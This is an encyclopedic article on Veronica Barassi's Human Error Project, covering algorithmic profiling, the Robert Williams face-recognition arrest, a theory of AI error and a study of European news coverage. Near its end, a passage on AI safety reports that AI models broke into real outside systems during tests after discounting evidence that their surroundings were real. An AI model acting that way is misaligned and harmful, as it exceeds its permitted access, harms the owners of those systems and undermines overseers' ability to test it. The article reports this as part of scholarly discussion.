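# The Human Error Project: Veronica Barassi's research on how AI misreads people and how Europeans dispute it

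## What the project is and what it means by "human error"

The Human Error Project is a research project at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland on the mistakes artificial intelligence makes about people and how Europeans argue over them. The anthropologist Veronica Barassi launched it in 2020 and led its team of five. Its full title is *The Human Error Project: AI, Human Rights and the Conflict over Algorithmic Profiling*.

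Algorithmic profiling means using computers to infer a person's traits or predict their behaviour from data about them, often to inform a decision about that person. According to the Human Error Project's *Aim, Questions and Visions*, employers, banks and insurers judge applicants this way, and officials use it to decide who has a right to asylum or who is likely to commit a crime. The data often comes from sources unrelated to the decision. Barassi's *The Human Error of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an article for the Italian magazine Agenda Digitale, describes an American case. US immigration officers had access to CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database of more than 400 million names, addresses and user records, which over 80 suppliers of water, gas, electricity, telephone, internet and cable television had gathered from their customers. Investigators also use CLEAR in fraud and money-laundering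 cases, and authorities use it in decisions about child custody.

### Origins in a study of children's data

Barassi came to the subject through Child | Data | Citizen, a study of families that Barassi ran from 2016 to 2019. It examined the data that companies collect about children, from pregnancy apps to toys, school platforms and doctors' portals. In a 2018 interview in Los Angeles, a parent whom Barassi calls Cara compared targeted advertising to gossip, because somebody picks up a piece of information, infers something about you and gets it wrong. Other families misled the trackers on purpose, by censoring themselves or by "playing with the algorithm", so a profile built on their data would record evasions as preferences.

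In the Human Error Project's *The Datafied Citizen and AI Error*, Barassi concluded that companies may combine a child's school, health and home data under one identity without the resulting profile being accurate, explainable or fair. The later project took up roughly these three concerns. Cara's complaint was about advertisements, though, and a badly aimed advertisement does little harm. To show that human rights are at stake, Barassi must also claim that the data companies collect to sell things is no longer separate from the data authorities use to grant or refuse rights. CLEAR is good evidence for this in the United States, but Barassi grants that the European Union protects personal data better.

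The first public statement of the idea was a submission to the European Commission, which was consulting on its White Paper on AI. In Child Data Citizen's *The Human Error in AI and Children's Rights* (2020), a post on the website of the earlier study, Barassi gives the date as 13 June 2020; the university's catalogue entry for Barassi's *The Human Error in AI and Children's Rights* (2020) has May. The submission made four demands:

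- The Commission should treat every system that profiles people for data-driven decisions as high-risk.
- Anyone using AI to decide on individual rights should have to tell the people concerned, and offer them an appeal and human oversight.
- Developers should not train profiling systems on data gathered before a person turned 18.
- Companies should delete children's data that they have picked up through adults' profiles, and should not use, sell or share it.

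### Bias, inaccuracy and un-accountability

The project's name refers to a sales argument for automation. Institutions automate decisions partly to "avoid the human error", but Barassi argues that the systems bring human error with them. The team uses "the human error of AI" as an umbrella term for three things.

*Bias* here means the cultural values and inequalities that a system takes on from the people and societies that made it. Engineers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean a skewed dataset. Barassi holds that every database reflects the society that produced it, so developers have no clean data to replace the dirty data and can reduce bias but not remove it.

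*Inaccuracy* covers false or partial conclusions drawn from everyday data taken out of context. Cara's gossip is an example. The record of a search or purchase doesn't include the reason for it, so the software infers one.

*Un-accountability* is the condition in which nobody can explain, check or effectively challenge a system's output.

The project's texts differ on how strong a claim the three parts of the definition support. On its website, the Human Error Project calls AI systems "often (if not always)" fallacious in reading humans. In the 2020 submission and the Agenda Digitale article, Barassi says such systems will always be inaccurate and biased. The weaker claim could be tested by counting errors. The stronger one follows almost from the definition of bias, since people make every system, so it gives little help in telling a tolerable system from one that a government ought to ban,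 though Barassi does think some should be banned. A 2024 article by the project discusses the theory of AI error at length.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

Barassi opened the Agenda Digitale article with the case of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 for a theft he had not committed. She calls him Robert Julian-Borchak. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, describes the case as the first publicly reported wrongful arrest from a false face recognition match (*Williams v. City of Detroit*). The details below come mostly from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which gives one side of a lawsuit.

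In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Five months later a detective had the Michigan State Police run a face recognition search on a still from the shop's camera. This software turns a face into a digital code, compares it with the codes of stored photographs, and returns a list of possible matches ranked by confidence. The state police sent back one name, Williams's, based on an expired driving licence photo. A second detective then showed Williams's current licence photo, along with five other people's photos, to a security contractor. The contractor, who had seen the theft only on the shop's footage, picked Williams. A magistrate issued a warrant, and on 9 January 2020 officers arrested Williams in front of his wife and two daughters and held him for about thirty hours.

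Barassi does not sort the case under the three headings, but it can be sorted that way, and bias is the easiest to find. The complaint cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which false matches were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones, with differences of up to a hundredfold between countries. The company whose software the Michigan State Police used recommended two suppliers of algorithms. One had submitted two algorithms to the tests, and both misidentified Black people far more often than white people. The other had not entered that part of the tests. These group error rates make it more likely that race played a part in this match, but they do not prove it, because the image was poor enough to mislead a system about anyone. The thief wore a baseball cap, and the camera filmed from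 above, at a distance and in bad light.

Inaccuracy fits the case more loosely. Neither picture was meant for the use the police made of it, and Williams's newer licence photo, also on file, did not come up as a likely match. That alone might have made an investigator hesitate. But the software confused two faces rather than drawing a conclusion about Williams's character or intentions, which is the kind of misreading Cara had in mind and most of Barassi's examples of inaccuracy concern.

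Un-accountability is the most instructive part, because little of it came from the algorithm. The state police's report gave no confidence score and none of the other candidates, and the Detroit police asked for neither. The report did carry a warning in capitals that the match was not a positive identification. The detective's request for a warrant nevertheless called it a "hit", and left out the quality of the still, the expired licence and the fact that the contractor had witnessed nothing. The magistrate had no means of checking the match because the detective had withheld the grounds for doubt. Detroit's own police chief called the detective's conduct sloppy, and without it the false match would have remained a weak lead. Barassi's claim that police arrested Williams "only because of an error" in an AI system is therefore too simple.

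The June 2024 settlement addressed this human part. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024), Detroit police may not seek a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a line-up. Officers must record the quality of the picture they searched with and how many other photos of the same person were in the database but did not come up. The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. These terms are meant to prevent wrongful arrests on the assumption that the software will keep making mistakes, and they do not make it more accurate. This approach is close to what Barassi means by learning to "coexist" with the human error of AI.

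### The question the project asks

By 2020 other scholars had done a good deal to show that automated systems reproduce racism, sexism and class inequality. The team accepts those findings and asks "What next?" It studies what people do once they know that AI misreads human beings, and how journalists, activists and company founders explain the errors, whom they blame and what they want done. The project starts from the premise that profiling systems misread people, so it does not measure error rates or audit software.

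The approach owes much to Claudia Aradau of King's College London and Tobias Blanke of the University of Amsterdam. In their paper *Algorithmic Surveillance and the Political Life of Error* (2021), "political life" means the way people use errors as arguments in scientific and public disputes. The paper compares nineteenth-century police measurement with face recognition today. Alphonse Bertillon, who identified suspects by the dimensions of their bodies, limited error by drilling the clerks who took the measurements. Engineers who train a machine learning model instead measure the distance between the model's output and the data and adjust the model to close it, so each remaining error is a reason to collect more data. When critics showed that face recognition failed on darker-skinned people, one result was a large effort to collect more images of faces in Africa and Asia.

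Engineers also choose which errors a system is more likely to make. They can set up a police system to catch nearly every suspect but flag many innocent people, or to flag few innocent people but miss some suspects. This helps explain why police forces have adopted the technology despite its high error rates. Campaigners who object to the technology because of its errors will have a weaker argument as the software improves. The British group Big Brother Watch recognised this and said it would oppose live face recognition even if it became accurate.

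Barassi's team adopted this work's approach of following error through public argument. Aradau and Blanke set aside definitions and taxonomies of error, but her St. Gallen project begins with its own taxonomy.

The project focuses on Europe because most influential research and journalism on the subject comes from the United States and deals with American inequality. The team also expected European countries, inside and outside the EU, to argue about AI in their own ways. Barassi cites a Wired Italia investigation which found that foreign citizens made up 80 per cent of the entries in the Italian police's face recognition database. Her early argument, however, relies mostly on the Williams, Cara and CLEAR cases, which is a little awkward because all three are American.

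### Design, team and funding

The team studied three fields: the media, civil society organisations and business. It planned to use organisational mapping to establish which groups are active in a field, 100 in-depth interviews, and critical discourse analysis, a close reading of texts to show how their language and framing express and sustain power. The institute's page, the University of St. Gallen's *Human Error Project*, labels the third field "Business", but it covers only what the team calls critical tech entrepreneurs, founders and business people who doubt mainstream AI practice. The project has no separate strand for the police forces, banks and software vendors that do the profiling, so its design gives far more attention to critics of profiling than to its users.

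Barassi moved from Goldsmiths, University of London, to the University of St. Gallen in 2020. She led the central two-year investigation with money from St. Gallen's Basic Research Fund. Antje Scharenberg, a postdoctoral researcher, studied how profiling affects human agency. Philip Di Salvo, who joined as a second postdoctoral researcher in 2022, studied the journalists who cover AI errors.

The two doctoral projects covered different subjects. Marie Poux-Berthe graduated in February 2025 with a thesis on how older adults in France relate to technology, described in the University of St. Gallen's *On Digital Ageism and Beyond*. A related 2022 conference paper from the project, *Ageist technologies, ageist societies?*, drew on 200 French media articles and observation of five industry and policy events. It found ageist portrayals of older people alongside false hopes of what technology could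 do for them. Rahi Patra, who trained in information technology, began with health surveillance and now studies how surveillance technologies carry caste practices into the lives of Dalits, the people at the bottom of India's caste order. The University of St. Gallen's *Techno-colonialism, Caste and Health in India* lists that dissertation as still in progress.

### Output and dates

The team collected news articles from September 2020 and published its first report, *AI Errors?* by Barassi, Scharenberg and colleagues, in December 2022. Its second report, *Civil Society's Struggle Against Algorithmic Injustice in Europe* by Scharenberg, Barassi and Di Salvo, came out in 2024. The team also held a public conference in St. Gallen in June 2024.

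The conference shared its name with a podcast, "Machines That Fail Us". Di Salvo hosted it, and the Swiss National Science Foundation funded it through its Agora scheme. The first season had five episodes between March and July 2024. In the first episode, the University of St. Gallen's *Machines That Fail Us #1* (2024), the team explained its idea of human error. Later episodes covered journalism, civil society and alternative futures for AI. The second season, with five more episodes from January to July 2025, moved from profiling to disinformation, the hidden labour behind AI, regulation in Brazil, art and the climate.

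The project's subtitle changed at least twice. In June 2020 Barassi announced a project on "AI, Algorithmic Bias and the Failure of Digital Profiling"; by May 2021 the subtitle began "AI, Human Nature", and the reports use "AI, Human Rights". Sources also disagree on the launch year. Barassi's personal website gives 2021, but the project's site gives 2020, as does Barassi's post for the London School of Economics' media blog. It must have been 2020, because the news analysis was under way that September.

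The project's end date is less clear. The University of St. Gallen's profile *Veronica Barassi* dates the project 2020 to 2023. According to the Human Error Project's *When machines fail us*, the team held the 2024 conference "to mark the end" of the project. Yet the institute's page and the university's research database, under the University of St. Gallen's *The Human Error Project*, still list it as ongoing. Most likely, the funded research finished in 2023, publication and public events continued into 2024 and the podcast into 2025, and nobody updated the two listings. The latest post on the project's site is the podcast episode of 28 July 2025.

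Barassi has since returned to research on families. Her new project, "Persuasive Machines", studies how conversational AI influences adolescents at home. It began on 1 September 2026 with funding from the Swiss National Science Foundation, as she explains in an interview for the University of St. Gallen's *New SNSF-Project at HSG explores AI persuasion in family life* (2026).

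## A theory of why AI misreads people

The Human Error Project began with three faults in AI (bias, inaccuracy and un-accountability), but the team had not yet defined "error". After generative AI spread, Barassi (2024) set out to do so in *Toward a Theory of AI Errors*, an article for the Harvard Data Science Review.

### From engineering fault to mistaken knowledge

Barassi starts by disagreeing with computer scientists, who treat failure as something they can predict and learn from. An engineer collects a model's mistakes, looks for a pattern, and changes the data or the design until the mistakes are rarer. Barassi thinks this leaves out most of what failure is. She calls failure a "complex social reality" that arises where data, technological design and structural inequality meet. Commodification (here, the trade in people's data) and everyday political conflict also contribute.

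These causes help explain why failures hurt some people more than others, but not what is wrong with the judgement itself. Barassi explains that using the theory of error, a philosophical account of what a mistaken cognition is and how it arises. She traces AI failures to "erroneous knowledge production", specifically to "mischaracterizations and flawed cognitive relations". A cognitive relation is the link between a knower and the thing known, and it is flawed when the knower takes the thing for something else. Examining an AI system therefore means asking what relations and judgements define it. Barassi expects the answer to reveal deep limits on what such systems can understand about social life, and she wants people to learn to coexist with the systems' failures.

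In *Reporting AI Errors?*, a post on the project's website, Patra writes that the team draws on philosophy for this, "especially Indian Philosophy". Indian schools argued about error for centuries, often over simple mistakes such as mistaking a rope for a snake. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *Theories of error in medieval Indian philosophy* credits Maṇḍana Miśra (c. 660–720) with the first comprehensive overview. The schools explained the rope mistake differently. Nyāya philosophers held that the person remembers a real snake from elsewhere and assigns it to the rope. Followers of Prabhākara, in the Mīmāṃsā school, held that the person has a partial perception of the rope and a memory of a snake, and fails to notice that the two are separate.

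Neither account concerns software, but both fit profiling rather well. Suppose a bank's records correctly show that a loan applicant has moved house three times in two years, and that earlier customers with frequent moves failed to repay. The mistake, if there is one, is assigning other people's history to this applicant. The profile can therefore be false even when every record in the database is correct.

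### A mistaken picture of the person

Indian philosophers also used their theories to explain how ignorance leads people to misunderstand the universe. Barassi likewise moves from single mistakes to a mistaken picture of the human being, and she draws on anthropology to do it. In her post for the London School of Economics' media blog, she quotes the American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, who argued in 2008 that Western civilisation rests on "a perverse and mistaken idea of human nature". Sahlins meant the belief that people are naturally greedy and quarrelsome and need a strong order to restrain them. Barassi worries that developers, most of them in the West, are building their own society's ideas about people into machines. She calls the result human reductionism, because thin and stereotyped data are used in place of experience.

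Barassi also cites the "dividual", a Melanesian idea of the person that the British anthropologist Marilyn Strathern described in 1988. A dividual consists of relations with other people, whereas the Western individual is self-contained. A credit score doesn't account for dividuals, because it attaches one number to one person even where relatives pool their money and decide together who repays. Barassi (2022) adds in the conference paper *AI and the Western Illusion of Human Nature* that such ideas are political, since algorithms have replaced paperwork as the means of establishing official truths about people.

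*Anthropology for AI* (Schmer-Galunder, 2025) makes a similar argument about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values. It argues that developers mistook one culture's view of people as "bounded, rational, utility-maximizing individuals" for human nature, then built machines to serve that caricature.

Anthropologists make a good case that these categories are local, but local categories don't necessarily give wrong answers. An insurer that classifies everyone as an individual may still predict claims well among people who think of themselves differently. The word "misread" also implies that a correct reading exists. If every idea of the person is a cultural construction, Barassi needs to say whose idea is the standard. The most plausible standard is the profiled person's own idea, which would make a right of reply more important than a better model.

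Barassi objects to the word "hallucination", the usual term for falsehoods that a chatbot presents as fact. According to the website Ethical Psychology, she thinks the word credits machines with human-like cognition when they only compute probabilities. Designers put persuasive, realistic output ahead of accuracy, so the falsehoods are not a malfunction. A flaw in a foundation model, a large model that companies adapt for many products, can spread to all of those products, including ones hospitals use.

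Her own vocabulary carries a similar risk. If a language model has no cognition, it can't have a flawed cognitive relation to anything. Whoever is mistaken must be a person, such as the developer who chose the data or the official who believed the output.

### What 97 per cent accuracy leaves out

Patra remarks that a system that is 97 per cent accurate still has a 3 per cent margin of error, which can do serious harm when the system profiles people. The problem is worse than the remark suggests, because false alarms can outnumber correct ones when a trait is rare. The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from the project.

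Suppose officials screen 100,000 people for a trait that 1 per cent of them have. The software flags 97 per cent of the people with the trait (its sensitivity) and clears 97 per cent of those without it (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Do not have it | 2,970 | 96,030 | 99,000 |
| Total | 3,940 | 96,060 | 100,000 |

About three flags in four are false, because people without the trait are 99 times as numerous as people with it. A program that flagged nobody would be 99 per cent accurate, so an accuracy figure alone is almost useless here. If half the population had the trait, 97 per cent of the flags would be correct. If engineers raised the specificity to 99.9 per cent, the false flags in the original example would fall from 2,970 to 99.

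All of this is statistical error, a mismatch between the software's label and the facts. Engineers can count it and often reduce it. Barassi's sense of error is wider and includes profiles that are statistically correct. For example, software that predicts which families will be reported for child neglect might flag a mother whose electricity has been cut off, and six months later a neighbour might report her. The prediction would count as correct. But a report doesn't prove neglect, and poor families in crowded housing may simply attract more reports. A caseworker who reads "high risk" may then mistake a mother who couldn't pay a bill for a careless parent.

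Statisticians call part of this problem construct validity, or whether a measure captures what its users think it captures. Investigators could test it by visiting a random sample of families and comparing actual neglect with reported neglect. They would still have to decide whether an unpaid bill is a sign of carelessness or hardship, and error rates don't measure that judgment.

### Structural and technical causes

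The Human Error Project bases its claim that AI systems are "often (if not always)" fallacious about people on the combination of the three faults it identifies. There is plenty of evidence for "often", but "always" does not follow. A lack of transparency makes errors hard to find but does not cause them, since a prediction that nobody can explain may still be right. In *There's a Struggle over AI and Journalism Is at the Center*, Di Salvo goes further and writes that AI is fallacious and biased "and always will be". This is a safe claim if it means that some errors will always remain, but not if it means that every profile is false, because any system that sorts most people correctly would be a counterexample.

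The team also holds that the fault is structural. According to the University of St. Gallen's summary of the podcast episode on the human error of AI, the researchers describe errors as systemic and "not mere technical glitches". Barassi and Di Salvo introduced an issue of the Annals of the Fondazione Luigi Einaudi, *The Failed Epistemologies of AI?*, whose editorial statement makes the stronger claim that AI errors are "the direct expression of the structural inequalities of our societies". The issue's contributors write on subjects such as the controversy over Google's Gemini and synthetic history, patients' redress for harm from healthcare AI, and the role of flaws in stories about artificial general intelligence.

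One case that fits the structural account well is Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. According to FAS's *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, false matches led to confrontations and bans, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and to the search of an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years and noted more false matches in shops serving mainly Black and Asian communities.

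As of March 2026, FAS also counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches. In one, police detained Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although footage showed the suspect was not pregnant. As in the Williams case, police could have caught the mistake without better software.

Other errors have little to do with inequality. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that ordinary training would produce errors even if the training data contained none. A model learns from patterns, and an obscure person's birthday follows no pattern. If the date appears only once in the training data, the model has little basis for telling it from any other plausible date. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays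 wrong after its first stage of training. The paper also finds an institutional reason why the problem persists. Most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. Changing the scoring rule would be both a technical fix and a change in professional habits.

Tests of face software also count against the "direct expression" claim. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose tests the Williams complaint cited, reported in 2019 that the gaps between demographic groups depended on the algorithm, its application and its data. Buyers can now compare algorithms in NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. Its summary table, last updated in March 2025, shows how the rates of missed and false matches vary by age, sex and race.

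Age estimation is closer to profiling, because the software infers a trait instead of matching two pictures. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and demographic gaps were both falling among the newest algorithms. If the gaps directly reflected social inequality, they shouldn't shrink between software versions while society stays much the same. But people benefit from the gains only when agencies replace their old algorithms, which again depends on institutions.

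Age is also easier for engineers to work with because everybody has a date of birth, so they can measure each error and try to reduce it. There is no similar record of who is trustworthy or who would make a good employee. Software usually learns to assess such traits from earlier human judgments, and a lower error rate only means that it agrees with those judgments more closely. Barassi's structural explanation is most convincing for these traits.

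### The comparison with human judges

An institution that rejects a profiling system usually leaves the decision to an official, who also misreads people. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared New York City judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. They estimated that the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9 per cent with no rise in crime. Crime in this study meant mainly failure to appear in court. These are simulations, but they show that an error-prone system can still make fewer mistakes than the people it would advise.

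Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* argues that AI errors differ from human ones in their "weirdness", not in their frequency or severity. People tend to go wrong at the edges of their knowledge, so colleagues can guess where to check. Chatbots, by contrast, have told users to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. A machine with a lower error rate may therefore be harder to supervise, because its remaining mistakes are harder to anticipate. This is a good reason to take un-accountability seriously even when a system is more accurate than the official.

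Accuracy also doesn't settle whether profiling is legitimate. Even if software could predict perfectly who will miss a court date, people could still disagree about whether a state may jail someone for something they have not yet done. A theory of error can't easily supply an objection to software that makes no errors. Aradau and Blanke argue that criticism of errors can help developers, and TU Delft's *The political dimension of algorithmic error* gives an example. In the art project *Choreographic Camouflage*, dancers move unpredictably to trick software that analyses how people walk, which also shows developers the kind of movement the software can't yet handle.

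### The quarrel with AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm, including by escaping human control. Patra complains that its literature lacks a theory of failure, and that critical scholars such as Safiya Noble, Ruha Benjamin and Meredith Broussard write about "glitches" without drawing on a theory of errors.

Safety researchers can reply that they have several accounts of how failures arise. Patra's own examples include a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which sorts accidents by cause. Designers may give a system the wrong objective or one that is impractical to check often, or the system may behave badly while learning or in unfamiliar conditions. *AI Failures* (2020) distinguishes omissions in a design, errors of commission (such as when a device mistakes a nearby event for a command), and wrong interpretations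 of input.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the "cognitive errors" of agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, into failures of observation, understanding, decision and action. A coding agent might overlook part of a codebase and plan to duplicate it, or misunderstand what a subscription is and leave out recurring billing. The paper states that the term does not imply a human-like mental state, and Barassi's term "cognitive relations" would benefit from the same clarification.

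Patra still has a point, because these accounts mostly measure failure against the task that somebody set. An agent that faithfully applied a discriminatory benefits rule would commit no cognitive error. Barassi wants to question the task as well. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), published in the same journal as her theory, shows that the two approaches can be combined. (AUC is a common measure of how well a classifier separates two groups.) The paper draws lessons from past disasters and calls for traceable requirements and responsibilities, and for engineers to treat social and organisational dynamics as "first-order engineering concerns".

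The disagreement is sharper over superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. In 2023 Di Salvo called existential concerns about AI "entirely speculative" and wrote that a conscious, hostile superintelligence existed only in science fiction and probably always would. His main objection was that such talk hides present harms. He cited The Markup, an American news outlet, which had investigated predictive policing software and found it very bad at predicting crime.

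Safety researchers answer that a capable system is dangerous if it pursues a goal its makers did not intend, even if it is neither conscious nor hostile. Evidence that AI makes mistakes is not reassuring either, because mistakes do more damage as systems gain power and independence.

AI has advanced a long way since then. By December 2026 the strongest models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, that its AI agents had found (Live Science, September 2026). Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests, after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. No machine yet outdoes people at everything, but Di Salvo's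 "probably always" looks much weaker than it did in 2023. Barassi's claim about profiling is less affected, because skill at mathematics is no evidence that a model can judge a custody case.

### Reception and rival accounts

Pasquinelli wanted a theory of AI error before Barassi did. In *Grammar of error for artificial intelligence* (2019), Pasquinelli complained that the AI industry dreams of superhuman cognition but does not adequately discuss its systems' limits and fallacies.

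*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by the computer scientist Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, makes the plainer argument that many AI products do not work and that debates about AI ethics too often assume they do. It sorts failures into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and misleading claims about what a product can do. A regulator could use these categories to decide which products to ban, which to send back for repair and which sellers to pursue. Barassi's theory helps less with those decisions, but it better explains why an institution would buy a product for an impossible task. In her account, the institution's managers believe that data is the key to understanding human nature.

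In *Oops?*, the introduction to a collection of essays on "sociotechnical errors", Ananny and Hudson (2025) cite Barassi's theory with approval. They add that some errors may be impossible to correct, because nobody can fully separate a system from the flawed thinking behind it, and because systems are poorly maintained and operate in complex surroundings. They do not test the theory, and they are more interested in who has the power to call something an error. One essay in the collection, by Eugene Jang, concerns healthcare companies that knowingly use faulty decision software because they profit from what patients experience as errors. A theory that attributes errors to flawed thinking fits this case badly, because the companies know the software is faulty.

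*Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI* (Campolo, 2026) traces the history of how researchers have modeled error. From the seventeenth to the nineteenth century, astronomers and mathematicians looked for a single law of error that would give them the most probable value from scattered observations. They arrived at the normal distribution, or bell curve, but scientists who studied perception, populations and heredity found errors that did not follow it. Machine learning researchers in the twentieth century no longer needed a single law, because their programs build up models of complex error distributions over many passes through the data.

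A language model learns from its wrong predictions of words, so the same process produces both its true and its false sentences. This is a problem for Barassi, because if the process itself is "erroneous knowledge production", she needs another explanation for why many of the answers are right. Campolo also observes that researchers now use error rates to compare models with people on tasks from coding to creative writing, and so keep revising the line between human and machine abilities.

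## What the news analysis found

Before Barassi published her theory of error, her team studied how newspapers explain AI errors. The study covers February 2020 to February 2022 and draws on 520 articles from 15 general-interest newspapers in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. The team chose these countries because they are Europe's biggest economies and leaders in AI, and because it knew the languages well enough to catch nuances. It also read some articles from other countries for context.

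That is about 35 articles per newspaper, or roughly three every two months. Whether this is a lot depends on how widely the team searched. Since the team picked articles that reported errors, the sample can't be used to estimate what share of all AI coverage mentions them.

### How the team read the articles

The team used critical discourse analysis, for which Patra cites the work of Teun van Dijk. An analyst starts with an article's wording, noting who acts in a sentence and who is missing from it, whom the journalist quotes, and what the article takes for granted. The analyst then looks for the same patterns across many articles and asks whose interests they serve.

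The invented headlines "Algorithm wrongly accuses thousands of benefit fraud" and "Ministry wrongly accuses thousands of benefit fraud" could describe the same event. The first presents the software as the culprit and leaves out the officials who bought it and acted on its output. One such headline matters little, but if most newspapers write this way, readers seldom encounter the idea that a ministry is accountable for its software. Both headlines contain "wrongly" and "fraud", so a simple count of such words would not distinguish them.

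The team drew on two views of what newspapers do. Barassi and colleagues cite the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who saw the news media as the centre of symbolic power and thought they help to construct people's sense of reality. Patra leans towards the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who saw the media as a place where people negotiate and contest meanings, so the team looked for contradictory stories and didn't expect a single message. Under either view, a study of articles can't show how readers interpreted them. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Disappointment or hype?* that audiences rarely just adopt a newspaper's framing, and that education, values and experience of the topic affect how they respond.

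### Recognition errors and their consequences

The first part of the report covers errors, inaccuracies and biases in face, speech and emotion recognition. A journalist can check a face match against the person's identity, and a transcript against the recording. Software that labels a face "angry" is much harder to check, because the person may only be squinting at the sun. A newspaper that quotes an accuracy figure for such software partly accepts the assumption that feelings show reliably on faces.

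The second part covers the effects of errors on employment, policing, health and what the report calls "social media censorship". The arrest of Robert Williams would fit in either part, since it involved both a false match, a subject of the first, and a careless warrant, a subject of the second. "Censorship" is a loaded word that a discourse analyst would pick out in a newspaper. A platform whose software deletes a harmless post by mistake has misclassified it, and calling that censorship accuses the platform of abusing its power.

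### Awe, fear and the comparison with people

Patra reports that journalists questioned whether algorithms can grasp the variety of human experience, which the team calls the "pluriverse". This question was central to how the journalists interpreted AI errors, and here they agreed with much of Barassi's argument.

The team criticized the rest of the coverage. Across the three countries, it found that journalists were fascinated by the power of AI, wrote about it with awe and fear, and tended to discuss AI errors "in a game of mirror with human error". One journalist might compare a biased algorithm with a biased recruiter and ask which misjudges people less. Another might treat a machine's mistake as proof that the machine can't have some human quality. Both are writing about the boundary between human and machine, which the team says they kept destroying and rebuilding. Journalists gave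 much less attention to structural injustice, human rights and the future of democracy.

This is a slightly unusual meaning of sensationalism, which normally suggests exaggeration. The team's conference paper on the subject has the phrase "The Sensationalization of Human/Machine Boundaries" in its title. In this sense, an article can be accurate, and even hostile to AI, and still be sensationalist if the contest between human and machine distracts from who is using the software on whom.

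Comparing AI with people can be useful, because a government choosing between software and officials ought to know which makes fewer mistakes. The study of New York bail decisions was an attempt to find out. The project's name also puts AI error beside human error, but Barassi's point is that machines inherit human mistakes, whereas the newspapers tended to treat people and machines as competitors.

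The complaint is stronger on remedies, where journalists stressed human oversight and "keeping the human in the loop". Several people were in the loop when Detroit police arrested Williams, and none of them stopped the arrest. An article that ends by calling for human oversight leaves open what the overseers will know and whether they will have any reason to object.

The team judged by reading how far awe and fear "overrode" the other themes. A sceptic would want to know how many of the 520 articles mention discrimination or rights, and whether a second reader would get a similar number. The team also stretched the finding in the magazine Third World Resurgence, where it cited the first report for the view that AI debates are "notoriously dominated by media hype and panic". The articles were chosen because they report errors in profiling, so they can't establish that about AI debates in general.

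The team presented the sensationalism paper at the conference of the International Association for Media and Communication Research in Lyon in July 2023 and then submitted it to a journal, but no journal version seems to have appeared. *The Mediated Lives of AI errors* (Barassi and Di Salvo, 2023) is another conference paper on European news from the same years.

### Health coverage

One part of the analysis was published in a refereed journal, Morals and Machines. In *AI Errors in Health?*, Barassi and Patra (2022) used the same 520 articles and found that journalists often wrote about errors in health AI from a "techno-solutionist" perspective, which treats an error as a defect that better technology will fix. The journalists rarely connected the errors with scientific bias, meaning distortions that were in medical data and measurements long before anyone trained a model on them.

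Suppose a hospital's sensors overestimate blood oxygen in patients with dark skin. A model trained on those readings could reproduce them perfectly and still miss patients who need help. Somebody would have to check the sensors themselves to find the problem, because even better software would match the sensors' readings.

Barassi and Patra conclude that people need to learn to coexist with technologies that will always be biased, instead of "fixing" them. The sensor example only partly supports this. Once doctors know about the fault, they can correct the readings or buy better sensors, which patients would surely prefer to living with the fault. Barassi and Patra are more convincing when they say that few people will look for such faults if the press never mentions them.

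Later evidence also suggests that coverage of AI in health is uncritical. The Constructive Institute (2025), which promotes balanced journalism, found that reports relied mostly on AI experts, doctors and people from industry, while patients were "virtually absent". Journalists therefore rarely quoted the people most likely to notice that a system has misread them.

### Industry voices and the dispute over hype

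In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford examined British coverage of AI and found, in Patra's summary, that industry and corporate voices frequently dominated the debate. This finding about who sets the terms of the news fits with the St. Gallen study's findings about how journalists tell it. A reporter who starts from a company's announcement will find it easier to write about how well the product works than about the rights of the people it sorts.

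*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) quotes another finding from the Reuters study, that right-leaning British outlets emphasised economics and geopolitics while left-leaning ones emphasised ethics, including discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy. If that divide still existed in 2020, a general finding about 15 newspapers hides the fact that some readers would have read about discrimination fairly often. The divide may not have lasted, though. Roe and Perkins later found no strong polarisation in British headlines about ChatGPT and AI.

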